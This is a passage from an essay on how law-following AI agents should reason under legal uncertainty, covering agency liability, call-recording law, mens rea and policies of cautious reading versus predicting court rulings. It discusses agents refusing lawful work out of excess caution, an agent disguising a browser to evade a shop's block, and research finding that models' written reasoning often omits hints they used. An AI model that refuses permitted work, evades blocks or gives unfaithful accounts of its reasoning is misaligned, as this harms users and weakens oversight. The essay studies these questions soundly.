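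The agent's conclusion about the kettle also depends on which of two respectable approaches it takes to the law-grounding problem. If it asks whether any actual person is breaking the law, the August ruling helps a great deal, because it makes Perplexity's liability unlikely and the user has her own account. If it asks what would be illegal for a human in its place, the ruling hardly helps, because the panel reasoned from the fact that the Assistant isn't a person. A human assistant who logged in to the user's account after Amazon had forbidden it would plainly be accessing Amazon's computers. *Power Ventures* and Kerr's agency test lead to different answers about whether the user's permission would be enough to make that access legal.

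Neither theory settles whether the agent should follow the terms of service. Breaking them may be a breach of contract by the user, which isn't a crime and falls outside the core of law that O'Keefe and colleagues care most about. A developer who wants an agent to respect contracts as well has to specify that.

### Whether call-recording software is an eavesdropper

Judges have also disagreed about whose act it is when software listens to a conversation. California's 1967 Invasion of Privacy Act forbids reading or learning the contents of a message in transit without every party's consent. Courts accept that a party can't eavesdrop on its own conversation. The difficulty arises when a business records or analyses calls with software that another company runs.

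The California Supreme Court laid some of the groundwork in *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), in which a wife had a lawyer listen on an extension telephone while she talked to her husband. The court distinguished repeating a conversation afterwards from letting in an "unannounced second auditor", and said that the auditor could be a person or a machine. A tape recorder that a party operates, however, is that party's way of remembering the call. AI software on another company's servers resembles both the second auditor and the tape recorder.

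Federal trial judges, who have to predict how California's highest court would read the state's law, have split between two tests. The extension test treats the software company as an extension of the business that hired it unless it uses the recordings for its own purposes. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a judge used this reasoning to dismiss a claim about software that recorded what visitors did on a weight-loss company's website. The capability test treats the software company as an outsider if it could use the contents for its own purposes, whether or not it does. A different judge of the same court adopted this test in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023).

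*Ambriz v. Google* (2025) applied the capability test to AI. The plaintiffs had phoned the customer-service lines of companies that used a Google product, which allegedly transcribed the calls and suggested replies to the human staff. Google argued that it was only supplying a tool. Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case, without deciding whether Google had broken the law. She reasoned that the statute punishes learning the contents of a message separately from using them, so requiring use would make part of the text pointless. At that stage, it was enough for her that Google allegedly could use the calls for its own ends, such as improving its models.

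Her argument from the text is strong, but the capability test, taken literally, covers almost any cloud service, because the company that stores the data can usually find a way to read it. The extension test avoids that result, but it makes the legality of recording a call depend on what the software company later does with the recording in private. An agent that answers a dentist's phone may not know whether the recording is legal under either test, because it can't see its developer's data practices during a call. It can usually avoid the question by telling callers about the software at the start and getting their consent, an easy solution that the kettle buyer doesn't have.

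An agent that concluded from the Amazon case that it is merely its user's tool could make serious mistakes here. The Ninth Circuit treated the Assistant as the user's means of reaching Amazon, while Judge Lin was willing to treat the maker of a tool as a third party to the conversation. The two decisions don't conflict, because they concern different statutes. Comet may now be subject to both kinds of law. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* describes a proposed class action, filed on November 27, 2026, which alleges that the browser kept sending Perplexity the full addresses of pages after users had switched off access to their browsing history. The suit relies partly on the California privacy act and seeks $5,000 for each violation. No court has ruled on it.

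### What an agent intends and knows

Lawyers may agree on who did an act but disagree about the state of mind behind it. Most serious offences require mens rea, a mental state such as intent or knowledge, and the CFAA covers only intentional access. The law firm ZwillGen reads the Ninth Circuit's opinion to mean that an agent can't intentionally access a computer because it isn't a person. On that view, a court has to look for intent in the people involved.

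In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a case decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal, a trading firm's program sold one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market price after a fault at an exchange. The exchange reversed the trades, and the firm sued. One issue was whether the seller had known that the buyers were making a mistake. Because the program did only what its programmer had written it to do, the court looked at what he had known and had in mind, and the majority found no such knowledge. This approach works for a program that follows fixed steps, but much less well for an agent that writes an advertisement its developer never imagined and its user never reads.

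The alternative is to ask about the agent's own state of mind. An agent leaves more evidence of this than most human suspects do, since a court might have its instructions, its plan and a written record of its reasoning. If a user tells an agent to get an order through, and its plan includes disguising the browser so that the shop can't block it, the plan is good evidence of an intent to evade the block, much like an incriminating email. But the written reasoning isn't always an accurate account. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints in test questions. When the models used a hint to choose an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Later models may do better, but a record that shows no wrongful intent is weak evidence, on its own, that the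 agent had none.

Philosophers disagree about what such evidence would have to show. For a realist, an agent knows that a claim is false only if some internal state functions as knowledge does in a person, for instance by storing the fact and influencing what the agent writes. For an interpretivist, an agent knows something if crediting it with that knowledge best explains its behaviour. Daniel Dennett defended a well-known version of this view in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Suppose an agent advertises a pill as safe although its files contain a study showing harm. A realist would ask whether the study affected the model's internal processing when it wrote the advertisement. An interpretivist would look at the agent's overall behaviour. If it praises the pill to customers but steers every doctor away from questions about side effects, the best explanation is that it knows the claim is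 false.

The interpretivist approach is closer to what juries do, because they can't look inside a defendant's head either. Its weakness is that a single false sentence could be either a lie or an ordinary error, and language models make plenty of errors. Realists can hope that research on how models work internally will make it possible to tell lies from errors, though expert witnesses would probably dispute the results for years.

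Unlike a court, an agent needs to know before it acts whether its own state of mind would make the act illegal. If an advertising claim is fraudulent only when the advertiser knows it is false, an agent could avoid breaking the law by not opening the file that would show the claim is false. US law partly prevents humans from avoiding liability this way. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court treated a defendant as knowing a fact if the defendant believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. An agent could adopt the same rule and check its files whenever it suspects that a claim is false.

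The rule is harder to apply when one copy of an agent reads the safety study and another writes the advertisement. O'Keefe notes that lawmakers may need a doctrine for deciding when several copies count as one actor. Corporate law has a partial model. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury decide what the bank knew by adding together what different employees knew. Other courts have been wary of this approach because a company could then be guilty when no employee is. The case for combining knowledge is stronger when the copies share files and could have asked each other.

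Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, suggest that the law should hold AI programs to objective standards, such as reasonable care, or presume that the programs intend the reasonably foreseeable consequences of what they do. This would avoid having to determine whether a program has a mind. An agent can apply this approach before acting, since it only has to ask what is likely to happen. The approach would be harsh as a rule for punishing people, because mens rea protects those who cause harm by accident. An agent doesn't need that protection, but its principal does, and would lose it if a court presumed intent in the agent and then attributed that intent to the principal.

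### Statutes that answer part of the question

Legislatures have settled some of these points in advance. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, provides that two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human knew of it or reviewed the terms. An agent's purchase of a kettle can therefore be a valid contract even if no human agreed to the price.

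Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed a plaintiff can't defend a civil suit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including that the AI didn't cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. The statute doesn't settle whether the developer or the user is responsible. Perplexity's main argument, that its customers are the ones visiting Amazon, isn't a claim about autonomy, so AB 316 wouldn't obviously affect it. The statute also creates no new duty, so a plaintiff still has to show that somebody did something wrong.

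The Law Commission of England and Wales, an independent body that recommends law reform, took a broader view in its July 2025 discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*. It was concerned about "liability gaps", cases in which an AI system causes harm and no person is legally responsible. It linked these gaps to the autonomy and opacity of AI systems, since a system may act without any human intending the result, and a court may be unable to find out why it acted. The commission raised the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, which would go further than O'Keefe's proposal of duties without rights, but it also noted the risk that developers would use such systems to avoid liability themselves. The paper was meant to start a discussion and made no proposals for reform.

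## Taking the most cautious reading

When an agent can't tell whether an act is legal, the simplest response is not to do it. Under the cautious-reading policy, the agent refrains whenever any defensible reading of the law forbids the act, even if it is nearly sure that a court would reject that reading.

Under the rule of lenity, courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favor, whereas an agent taking the most cautious reading treats the doubtful act as illegal. The two rules can coexist because a judge is deciding whether to punish somebody for a past act, while the agent has not yet acted and can still choose not to.

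### The case for holding back

Suppose a company tells its agent to delete all emails more than two years old, but last week a customer sent the company a furious letter. Under US law, a company must keep relevant records once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and lawyers could argue about whether one letter is enough. If the agent keeps the emails and the duty didn't apply, the company has paid a little for storage and can delete them next month. If the agent deletes them and the duty did apply, the customer may have lost her evidence for good. Keeping the emails is therefore better, even if the letter probably doesn't trigger the duty.

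Vague laws also work partly through fear. Drivers who must keep to a "reasonable" speed, and aren't sure what that is, leave themselves a margin because they don't want to be punished. An agent doesn't fear prison or disgrace, so it might go right up to its best guess at the limit. A cautious reading gives it a margin without that fear.

Copying an agent can make its legal errors more dangerous. If a thousand people each have a 10 percent chance of misreading a new statute, about a hundred will get it wrong, and lawsuits against the first few will warn the rest. If a thousand copies of one agent share a reading that has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, there is a 90 percent chance that none of them makes the mistake and a 10 percent chance that all of them do. The expected number of errors is a hundred either way. The copies do more damage only if harm grows faster than the number of errors,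 for example because a thousand claims bankrupt the company that owes compensation, or because the copies finish before any court has looked at the first case. Both seem realistic for software that acts in seconds. A shared cautious reading can also be wrong, in which case a thousand copies refuse to do something lawful.

The person harmed by a wrong reading of the law often had no say in it. Suppose a lender's agent isn't sure whether a privacy statute lets it tell an insurer about a borrower's hospital debts. Sharing that information unlawfully would harm the borrower and benefit the lender. If the agent withholds it unnecessarily, the lender loses out, but the lender chose the task and can pay a lawyer to resolve the doubt.

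The policy also leaves less room for the wishful thinking that Farnsworth and colleagues found in law students. To act on the permissive reading, the agent would have to conclude that no competent lawyer could defend the strict one, which is a much harder mistake to make than wrongly judging the permissive reading better.

### An early version for agreements between rivals

O'Keefe's *Law-Following AI 3* (2022) proposed a rule of this kind for a hypothetical case in which two companies are close to building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. The companies would like to share the profits and adopt common safety measures, so that neither neglects safety to get there first. But each fears that the other's agents would cheat, for example by secretly earning money and sending it straight to their own company's shareholders, from whom the rival could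 hardly recover it.

O'Keefe suggested that both companies promise to use only law-following agents, let a neutral inspector check them, and instruct the agents to assume that the agreement binds them. Any ambiguity in the agreement would be resolved in favour of more constraints on the agents and their principals. He expected the deal to give each side much more assurance than it would otherwise have, though not complete assurance.

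The rule suits a deal like this because both companies accept it in advance and the main danger is an agent that finds a loophole. A statute also affects people who never agreed to such a rule and may be worse off under it. Even within the deal, the rule can't resolve every ambiguity. If the companies disagree about how to divide a sum of money, one reading makes the first company pay more and the other makes the second pay more, so preferring the more restrictive reading doesn't settle the dispute.

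### When every option is forbidden

A most cautious reading exists only if at least one option is lawful under every plausible reading. There may be no such option, even if each reading allows the agent to do something. Doing nothing is an option too, but it may also be unlawful, since the law often punishes people for failing to act.

Emergency medicine in Idaho is an example. The federal Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986 (EMTALA) requires hospitals that take money from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, to stabilise patients whose emergency condition seriously threatens their health. Idaho's Defense of Life Act forbids abortion unless it is necessary to prevent the woman's death, with a narrow exception for some cases of rape or incest. A doctor who breaks the ban can lose her licence and go to prison for up to five years, according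 to the Los Angeles Times' *A federal judge blocks Idaho from prosecuting doctors for health-protecting abortions* (2026).

Suppose a woman arrives at an Idaho hospital after her waters have broken at 18 weeks. Her doctors expect her to survive if they wait, but she could lose her uterus to an infection. The hospital uses an agent to prepare orders, book operating rooms and arrange transfers, and one of the doctors asks it to book an abortion. If both laws are read strictly, Idaho's ban forbids the agent to book it and EMTALA forbids the hospital to withhold it.

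In *Moyle v. United States* (2024), Supreme Court justices disagreed about both EMTALA and Idaho's abortion ban. Justice Elena Kagan argued that EMTALA requires whatever treatment will stabilise the patient, which is occasionally an abortion, although the statute doesn't name particular treatments. Justice Samuel Alito replied that EMTALA also requires hospitals to protect the "unborn child", and that Congress must state the conditions on federal money unambiguously. Idaho's lawyers told the Court that the state's exception already covered the woman's condition, even if death wasn't imminent. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out that local prosecutors might disagree. Idaho's highest court had never endorsed the lawyers' reading, and had said that a doctor must believe the abortion is necessary to prevent death.

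If EMTALA requires the hospital to offer the abortion, withholding it is unlawful whatever Idaho's exception covers, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. If EMTALA doesn't require it, the abortion is a crime unless Idaho's exception covers her, in which case either choice is lawful. So once the courts have answered both questions, the hospital will have at least one lawful course. Until then, one plausible reading forbids performing the abortion and another forbids withholding it, so a cautious agent has no permitted option. Justice Barrett noted a further argument that Congress can't use funding conditions to make hospitals violate state criminal law. If that argument is right, Idaho's ban prevails even where EMTALA's text requires an abortion.

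A plausible reading of the law also forbids flying the woman to another state, because EMTALA restricts the transfer of patients who aren't yet stable. A flight also delays treatment. Hospitals nevertheless used transfers from January to June 2024, when the Supreme Court let Idaho enforce its ban in medical emergencies. According to Justice Kagan, Idaho's largest emergency provider airlifted pregnant women out of the state about every other week in that period, compared with once in the whole previous year.

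The agent could instead compare the penalties. Under Idaho's ban, the doctor could go to prison, while the penalties under EMTALA are mostly fines and the loss of Medicare money for the hospital. An agent that avoided the heavier penalty would always follow the ban. Sparing the doctors prison is a respectable aim, but the patient might lose her uterus as a result.

### Four years of changing answers

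The Idaho dispute also shows how long an agent might have to wait for an answer. In August 2022, B. Lynn Winmill, a federal trial judge, blocked the ban in emergencies covered by EMTALA. The Supreme Court suspended his order in January 2024 and dismissed the case in June without deciding it, which revived the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Allows Emergency Abortions in Idaho but Leaves Litigation Unresolved* (2024) describes the dismissal as a single unsigned sentence with four separate opinions.

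After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, the hospital group St. Luke's expected his Justice Department to drop the federal government's case and filed its own, *St. Luke's Health System, Ltd. v. Labrador* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho. Judge Winmill granted St. Luke's a temporary order on March 4, 2025. The Spokesman-Review reported that the department moved to dismiss its case the next day, which ended the earlier order in that case. Blanchard (2025) reported in *Emergency abortions are now allowed — at only some Idaho hospitals, judge rules* that Winmill's longer-lasting order, issued later that month, protected only St. Luke's and its medical staff. An agent in a St. Luke's emergency room could then book the abortion without putting the doctor at risk of prosecution, but the same agent at a competing hospital had no such assurance. The suit was unresolved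 in April 2026, according to *St. Luke's Health System, LTD. v. Labrador*, an online case summary by Yi and Coombe (2025) with later updates.

A separate suit by Stacy Seyb, a Boise doctor, relied on the Constitution. In August 2026, Judge Winmill ruled that Idaho couldn't prosecute doctors for abortions that prevent serious and lasting harm to a woman's health, including death by self-harm. He then limited the order to Seyb while the state appealed. On October 30, in *Seyb v. Members of the Idaho Board of Medicine* (2026), the Ninth Circuit suspended the narrowed order by two votes to one. The majority thought Idaho was likely to win because the Supreme Court had held in 2022 that the Constitution confers no right to abortion. The Ninth Circuit's order doesn't address EMTALA, and its schedule for written arguments runs into 2027. A few days after the order, Idaho voters rejected a ballot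 initiative that would have restored abortion rights, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Prop 1 fails* (2026).

### Refusals that break the law or hurt someone else

Refusal can be unlawful in routine matters too. An agent preparing a tax return full of doubtful questions can't decline to file it, because missing the deadline is a violation. It may still have the cautious option of filing on time without the doubtful deductions. That option exists because nearly all the doubt is about how much the taxpayer owes, and overpaying isn't illegal.

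An agent that prepares immigration detention decisions may work in a region whose appeals court hasn't ruled on the mandatory detention statute. One plausible reading of the statute requires the government to hold a man without a bond hearing, and another entitles him to ask for one. The first serves the public's interest in enforcing immigration law, and the second protects his liberty. The agent can't tell which reading is more cautious until somebody decides whose loss it should guard against.

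The law sometimes provides a neutral option. When two people claim the same insurance payout, the insurer can hand the money to a court and let them argue over it, a procedure called interpleader. An agent could start it immediately. This works because the money is still there when the court decides, but it wouldn't work for detention, because a month spent detained can't be given back.

Driverless cars face opposing duties many times on each trip. UK traffic law requires drivers to use due care and attention. McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, take this to include braking when necessary to prevent a collision and not braking unnecessarily when that could cause one, so a car can't satisfy both duties by always braking. The law also makes the driver responsible for children's seat belts, and it is unclear who will have that duty when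 there is no driver. McLachlan and colleagues suggest that a law-abiding car might have to check the belts and stop if a child isn't wearing one, or that the duty might pass to an adult passenger. On a cautious reading, the car should stop, but if a child unbuckles on a motorway, stopping in the lane could kill everyone in the car. It would be more sensible to warn the adults and look for a safe place to pull over, which requires weighing the risk to the unbelted child against the risk of stopping.

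### What caution costs when it is possible

Where a cautious option does exist, the agent gives up whatever lawful benefit the doubtful act would have brought. Richard Craswell and John Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out how far people who fear a penalty will hold back when they don't know exactly where the legal limit lies. Each person chooses how far to take some activity. In the simplest version, she picks the level *x* that maximises

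*B(x) − p(x) × D*,

where *B(x)* is her gain, *p(x)* is the chance that a court will hold her liable, and *D* is the penalty. Uncertainty affects her in two ways. She may go over the limit and escape a penalty, which encourages her to do more. But each step back also lowers her chance of a penalty, even if she was already within the limit, which encourages her to do less. Craswell and Calfee found that a small amount of uncertainty tends to make people too cautious and that a large amount can make them not cautious enough.

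Suppose a statute lets a shop keep its customers' purchase records for "a reasonable time". A court would probably read this as six months, but the shop knows only the chances in this table. Dollar amounts are in thousands.

| Months kept | Gain from the records | Chance of a penalty | Expected result if the penalty is 100 | Expected result if the penalty is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 0% | 30 | 30 |
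| 4 | 38 | 2% | 36 | 37.8 |
| 5 | 45 | 10% | 35 | 44 |
| 6 | 50 | 30% | 20 | 47 |
| 7 | 54 | 50% | 4 | 49 |
| 8 | 57 | 70% | −13 | 50 |

If the statute plainly said six months, the shop would do best to keep the records for six months under either penalty. With the vague statute and the heavy penalty, it does best to delete them after four months, giving up 12 of lawful gain. With the vague statute and the light penalty, it does best to keep them for eight months and accept the risk.

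An agent that always takes the most cautious reading would ignore the last two columns. If a competent lawyer could defend the view that four months is too long, the agent would delete the records after three months and give up 20, more than the shop that fears the heavy penalty would. It would do so whether the penalty was a small fine or a prison sentence. This consistency is useful where penalties are too low to deter a company, but it means the agent gives up as much to follow a trivial rule as a serious one.

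The problem also gets worse as tasks get longer. If each step has an independent one-in-twenty chance of raising a defensible objection, an agent will get through a forty-step task without one only about 13 percent of the time.

### How people behave under unclear penalties

Medical care in Texas shows how much harm holding back can do. A Texas statute that took effect in September 2021 let private citizens sue anyone who performed an abortion after the detection of cardiac activity, except in medical emergencies. Nambiar and colleagues (2022), in *Maternal Morbidity and Fetal Outcomes*, followed 28 women at two Dallas hospitals who developed serious complications at or before 22 weeks of pregnancy. Their doctors waited until the woman's life was in immediate danger, which took nine days on average. Fifty-seven percent of the women suffered a serious complication, compared with 33 percent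 of patients in similar circumstances who ended their pregnancies immediately in states without such laws. The study was small, and the comparison figure came from other hospitals.

The study can't show how much of the delay was excessive caution, because nobody knows how Texas courts would have applied the exception to each patient. If the statute did forbid earlier treatment, the doctors were obeying it. The Idaho airlifts raise the same doubt, since some hospitals were probably flying out women they could lawfully have treated if Idaho's lawyers described the exception correctly, but had little choice if Justice Kagan did. A brief from St. Luke's, which Justice Jackson quoted, described healthcare providers as "all but paralyzed by legal uncertainties". None of this settles whether either state's law is good policy, but it does suggest that when only a vague exception protects a professional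 from a severe penalty, she may not do everything the exception allows.

Fearing penalties, banks have dropped whole groups of customers, a practice called de-risking. In December 2012, HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion over breaches of US sanctions and failures to prevent money laundering. The next year, Barclays told many money-transfer firms that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, which many Somalis abroad used to send money to their families. It won a London court order that kept its account open for a time. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an association of non-profit groups, about two-thirds of US charities working abroad reported trouble with banks. Delayed transfers were a common complaint, but far fewer charities had lost an account.

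These cases are weaker evidence about unclear law, since a bank's doubt is often about the facts, such as who will finally receive a payment. Banks also have motives other than fear. The US Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023) identified profitability as the main reason that banks drop customers, because checking a small customer may cost more than the account earns. An AI agent could make such checks much cheaper, and so might serve some lawful customers whom a bank now turns away, but only if its policy let it act on what it found. An agent that took the most cautious reading would still stop if a lawyer could defend the view that the sanctions covered the payment.

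Doctors and bankers become less cautious when the stakes change or their lawyers reassure them. An agent that always followed the most cautious reading would handle every case as the most frightened doctor in a hospital would, until that reading was no longer defensible.

### How strictly an agent should obey

The drawbacks of caution are part of the larger question of how strictly an agent should follow the law, which O'Keefe and colleagues leave open. One of their reasons for tolerating some legal risk is that it can be hard to predict how a law will apply. They also cite the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt, who observed that officials adopt simple, broad rules because these are easy to write and administer, without expecting anyone to enforce them fully. Participants at the workshop on law-following AI similarly said that drivers resent perfect enforcement even of traffic laws they approve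 of.

Cautious reading is stricter than perfect enforcement, because the agent also obeys prohibitions that rest on readings courts would reject. If most people delegated their work to such agents, a legislature could pass a vague statute and get compliance with its broadest defensible meaning from the first day.

*Google's Driverless Cars Run Into Problem* (Richtel and Dougherty, 2015) describes a 2009 test in which a Google car couldn't get through a four-way stop because it waited for the other drivers to stop completely and they kept inching forward. Tesla took the opposite approach and let some of its cars roll slowly through stop signs, as many people do. In 2022, after US regulators objected, it recalled nearly 54,000 cars to remove the feature. Developers therefore can't assume that officials will give software the same leeway they give people, especially when the rule is as clear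 as a stop sign.

O'Keefe and colleagues add that a legal system probably needs some disobedience to develop. If every agent avoided every doubtful act, fewer disputes would reach the courts, and a wrong but defensible reading could survive untested for years. The Idaho cases show that this objection has limits, since St. Luke's and Seyb both sued over the ban instead of breaking it and waiting for a prosecutor. But a hospital group can afford to sue over a rule that affects its patients every month, while few people would sue to find out whether an agent may keep their purchase records for four months.

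A defender of the cautious policy can reply that it needn't apply to every case. O'Keefe and colleagues want a minimal policy that prevents the worst outcomes without paralysing the people who use agents. The agent would then take the cautious reading only when the act would do grave or irreversible harm if that reading were right. It would not delete the emails, but it could keep purchase records for five months and buy a kettle from a website whose terms of use are unclear.

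This reply answers most of the objections about the burdens of caution, but the agent must still decide which harms are grave. The legal penalty is a convenient but sometimes poor guide. Idaho's abortion ban carries a prison sentence and EMTALA doesn't, yet a woman who loses her uterus because her hospital violated EMTALA has suffered a grave and permanent harm.

The limit must also account for the harm from holding back. Killing is the clearest case of an irreversible act, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out in their workshop report that an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target can endanger the soldiers who rely on it. So the cautious reading is most attractive when the act could do grave or lasting harm and waiting could not. That is true in the case of the company's old emails, but not in the case of the man awaiting a bond decision, where the agent needs a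 way to choose between the two readings, or someone to choose for it.

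## Acting on the most likely court ruling

An agent preparing the immigration detention case can't tell which reading of the statute is more cautious, but it can try to predict which one a court would adopt. As of July 2026, federal appeals courts had favoured people in the detainee's position by six to two. If the appeals court for his region hasn't ruled, that count is decent evidence that he would win, so under the prediction policy the agent treats him as entitled to ask.

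The agent identifies the court whose ruling would settle the question, lists the plausible readings of the law, estimates how likely the court is to adopt each one, and acts on the most likely. Sometimes the answer depends on two courts. In the Idaho emergency, the state's highest court ultimately decides what the abortion ban's exception covers, while federal courts decide what EMTALA requires, so the hospital's agent has to predict both state and federal rulings.

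*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* offers a usable test for filtering the list of readings. Under that test, a reasonable interpretation relies on the text of the rules, has some legal or practical support, and doesn't contradict itself.

To predict whether a court would allow an act, an agent has to add up the chances of all the readings of the law that forbid it, not just pick the most probable reading. Suppose a lender's agent sees a 40 percent chance that a privacy statute lets it share a borrower's record, a 35 percent chance that the statute forbids this because the record is medical, and a 25 percent chance that the statute forbids it because the borrower never consented. The most probable reading allows the sharing, but there is a 60 percent chance that a court would forbid it. The agent also has to combine the chances on separate questions. If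 an act is legal only when three independent questions all go the agent's way, and each has an 80 percent chance of doing so, the act has only a 51 percent chance of being legal.

### Why an agent might defer to judges

O'Keefe and colleagues discuss acting on the most likely court ruling in the fourth question of their research agenda, which asks how a law-following agent should decide whether an act is likely to be illegal. They worry that an agent that instead worked out the law for itself might reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and that its readiness to act on them could threaten the stability of the legal order.

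Some scholars, for example, think the framers of the US Constitution meant to forbid paper money, and an agent that read all the historical evidence might agree. A debt-collection agent that acted on this view would keep chasing people who had already paid in paper dollars. An agent that predicted court rulings would treat those debts as paid, because no American court today would accept the argument.

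An agent that predicts court rulings also relies on the judgment of people who already have the authority to interpret the law. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that courts resolve disputes even when the law is controversial or indeterminate, and that conscientious people in the American legal system give weight to judges' interpretations even when no judgment binds them. They find the approach intuitively appealing but don't commit to it. Oliver Wendell Holmes went further and held that a legal duty is nothing but a prediction of what courts will do. An agent can sensibly rely on such predictions even if Holmes was wrong.

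The policy also helps with another of their concerns, how to tell whether an agent is trying in good faith to follow the law or only rationalising, because a forecast is easier to prove wrong than a clever legal argument. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues stress that explanation plays a crucial role in law, so an agent should record the steps that led to its estimate as well as the estimate itself. Otherwise a customer it turned away would have nothing to contest.

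### The Erie guess

American federal judges have made predictions of this kind for decades. Harvard Law School's *Can law exist without a lawmaker?* recounts that in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), the Supreme Court held that federal courts hearing disputes between people from different states must apply state law as the state's courts interpret it.

Often, when a federal judge has to apply a state law, the state's courts haven't interpreted it yet. The judge then predicts what the state's highest court would decide, which lawyers call an Erie guess. *An Erie Silence* (Shaull, 2019) cites a case in which a federal court had to decide whether Minnesota would let people sue a business for carelessly choosing an independent contractor, which the state's Supreme Court had never expressly allowed. Judges look at the state's earlier decisions, rulings on similar questions, considered remarks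 in opinions and other reliable evidence. They aim for the result the parties would have got in state court.

Clerkin (2021), in *Predicated Predictions*, tried to find every case in which a federal court predicted that a state's highest court would abandon its own precedent. He found 97. The state court later agreed with the prediction in 46 cases and disagreed in 21, after about eight years on average in both groups, and it hadn't decided the question in the other 30. The federal courts were therefore right in 69 percent of the cases where the state court had decided the question. These predictions were harder than ordinary Erie guesses because they went against the state court's existing precedent, so the figure is weak evidence of how often Erie guesses succeed in general.

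A prediction that a court later confirms may still have been right by luck. In 1973, a federal judge in Ohio predicted that the state would stop letting railroads use the victim's own carelessness as a defence in certain suits over crossing accidents. Ohio's Supreme Court reached that result ten years later, but only because a new statute had led it to drop the defence from negligence law altogether.

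Some scholars think federal judges shouldn't guess how a state court would rule. Glassman, in *Making State Law in Federal Court*, argues that they should exercise independent judgement on open questions of state law. Stephen Sachs, a Harvard law professor, objects on different grounds in Catholic University of America's 2025 discussion *Erie and the Nature of Law*. He argues that if a state court is about to make a new rule, guessing that rule is like guessing what a legislature will enact, and a judge who does so isn't applying the law as it stands.

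Glassman's argument doesn't apply to AI agents, because a federal judge has the authority to interpret the law and an agent has none. Sachs's argument does apply, at least where the agent expects a court to overturn a precedent. In *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson* (1989), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to follow its directly controlling decisions until it overrules them itself, even when its later decisions have undermined their reasoning. An agent could apply this rule only to binding precedents that forbid an act. It would obey those however likely a reversal seemed, but could stop relying on a precedent that permits an act once a reversal seemed likely.

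### Grounds that don't count

An agent's prediction can be accurate for reasons that have nothing to do with the law. O'Keefe and colleagues would bar the agent from assuming that it could bribe or intimidate judges or jurors, illegally hide evidence, commit perjury, or persuade the president to grant a pardon. Any of these could save the principal from punishment without making the act legal. In a Catholic University of America transcript, Sachs makes the same point about judges, who may not base an Erie guess on a state justice's known weakness for bribes or on which party in the case Al Capone prefers. He adds that judges don't ask whether the legislature is likely to change the law before the case ends.

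In most of these cases, the agent should predict how an honest court that knew everything the agent knows would rule on whether an action is legal. It should ignore the chance that nobody finds out or that the victim can't afford a lawyer. Who would win a lawsuit is a separate question. US officials can often defeat a suit for damages by showing that no earlier case had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful, and since 2009 courts have been free to dismiss such suits without deciding whether the official violated the Constitution. A police department's agent might therefore correctly predict that an officer would win a suit over a new kind of search without knowing whether the search was legal.

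Whether to base predictions on facts about individual judges is a harder question. In *Aguilar v. Flores* (1976), a federal judge in Iowa predicted that the state's Supreme Court wouldn't apply a certain statute, because justices who now made up its majority had criticised the statute in earlier opinions. An appeals court rejected the prediction, but four years later the Iowa court struck the statute down. Considering the justices' views therefore gave the better prediction in this case. Even so, Clerkin reports an objection from the law professor Michael Dorf, who fears that this method will lead people to see law as merely the judges' personal preferences.

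An AI agent could take this practice much further by building a profile of every judge in the country. The same act could then be legal or illegal depending on which judge got the case. A reasonable compromise would be to let the agent use what judges have written about the legal question but not their party, background or likely sympathy for the principal, though this would make its predictions somewhat less accurate.

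An agent might also be unusually good at writing legal briefs. If it counts on that skill when predicting a ruling, it will judge more acts legal whenever the other side is likely to have a weak lawyer. It should instead assume that both sides have equally good lawyers.

### When more than one court could hear the case

The US Tax Court hears cases from the whole country, but appeals go to different circuits. Since *Golsen v. Commissioner* (1970), it has followed the precedent of whichever appeals court would hear the taxpayer's appeal, even when that means treating two identical deductions differently. An agent that prepares tax returns can do the same. Trial Magazine's *The Enduring Problem of Erie Guesses* (2021) describes a similar task for federal judges managing mass lawsuits with claimants from many states, who may have to predict how each state's highest court would rule.

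This works if the agent can divide its work by place, but it can't always. Suppose that in 2015 an agent in California had a valid login to a database in Georgia and wanted to search it for a forbidden purpose. The Ninth Circuit didn't treat such searches as crimes under the CFAA, but the Eleventh did. Prosecutors can bring a federal case in any district where the offence began, continued or ended, so they could have chosen Georgia.

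The agent could instead have predicted how the Supreme Court would rule, since only that court could end the split. But it didn't rule until 2021, and a user convicted in Georgia in 2015 might have finished his sentence by then. It would be safer for the agent to refuse if any court that could hear the case would probably forbid the act. The strictest circuit would then govern people elsewhere, but only for acts that touch that circuit, and a careful company with customers in both places would face the same constraint.

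An agent may also be able to influence which court hears the case. An immigration detainee normally has to challenge his detention in the district where the government is holding him. An agent that assesses detainees and assigns them to detention centres could send a man from California to Texas, where the Fifth Circuit reads the law as denying him a bond hearing, and so make its prediction come true. The agent should therefore base its prediction on the court that would have heard the case if it hadn't moved him.

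### Rules that no judge will ever apply

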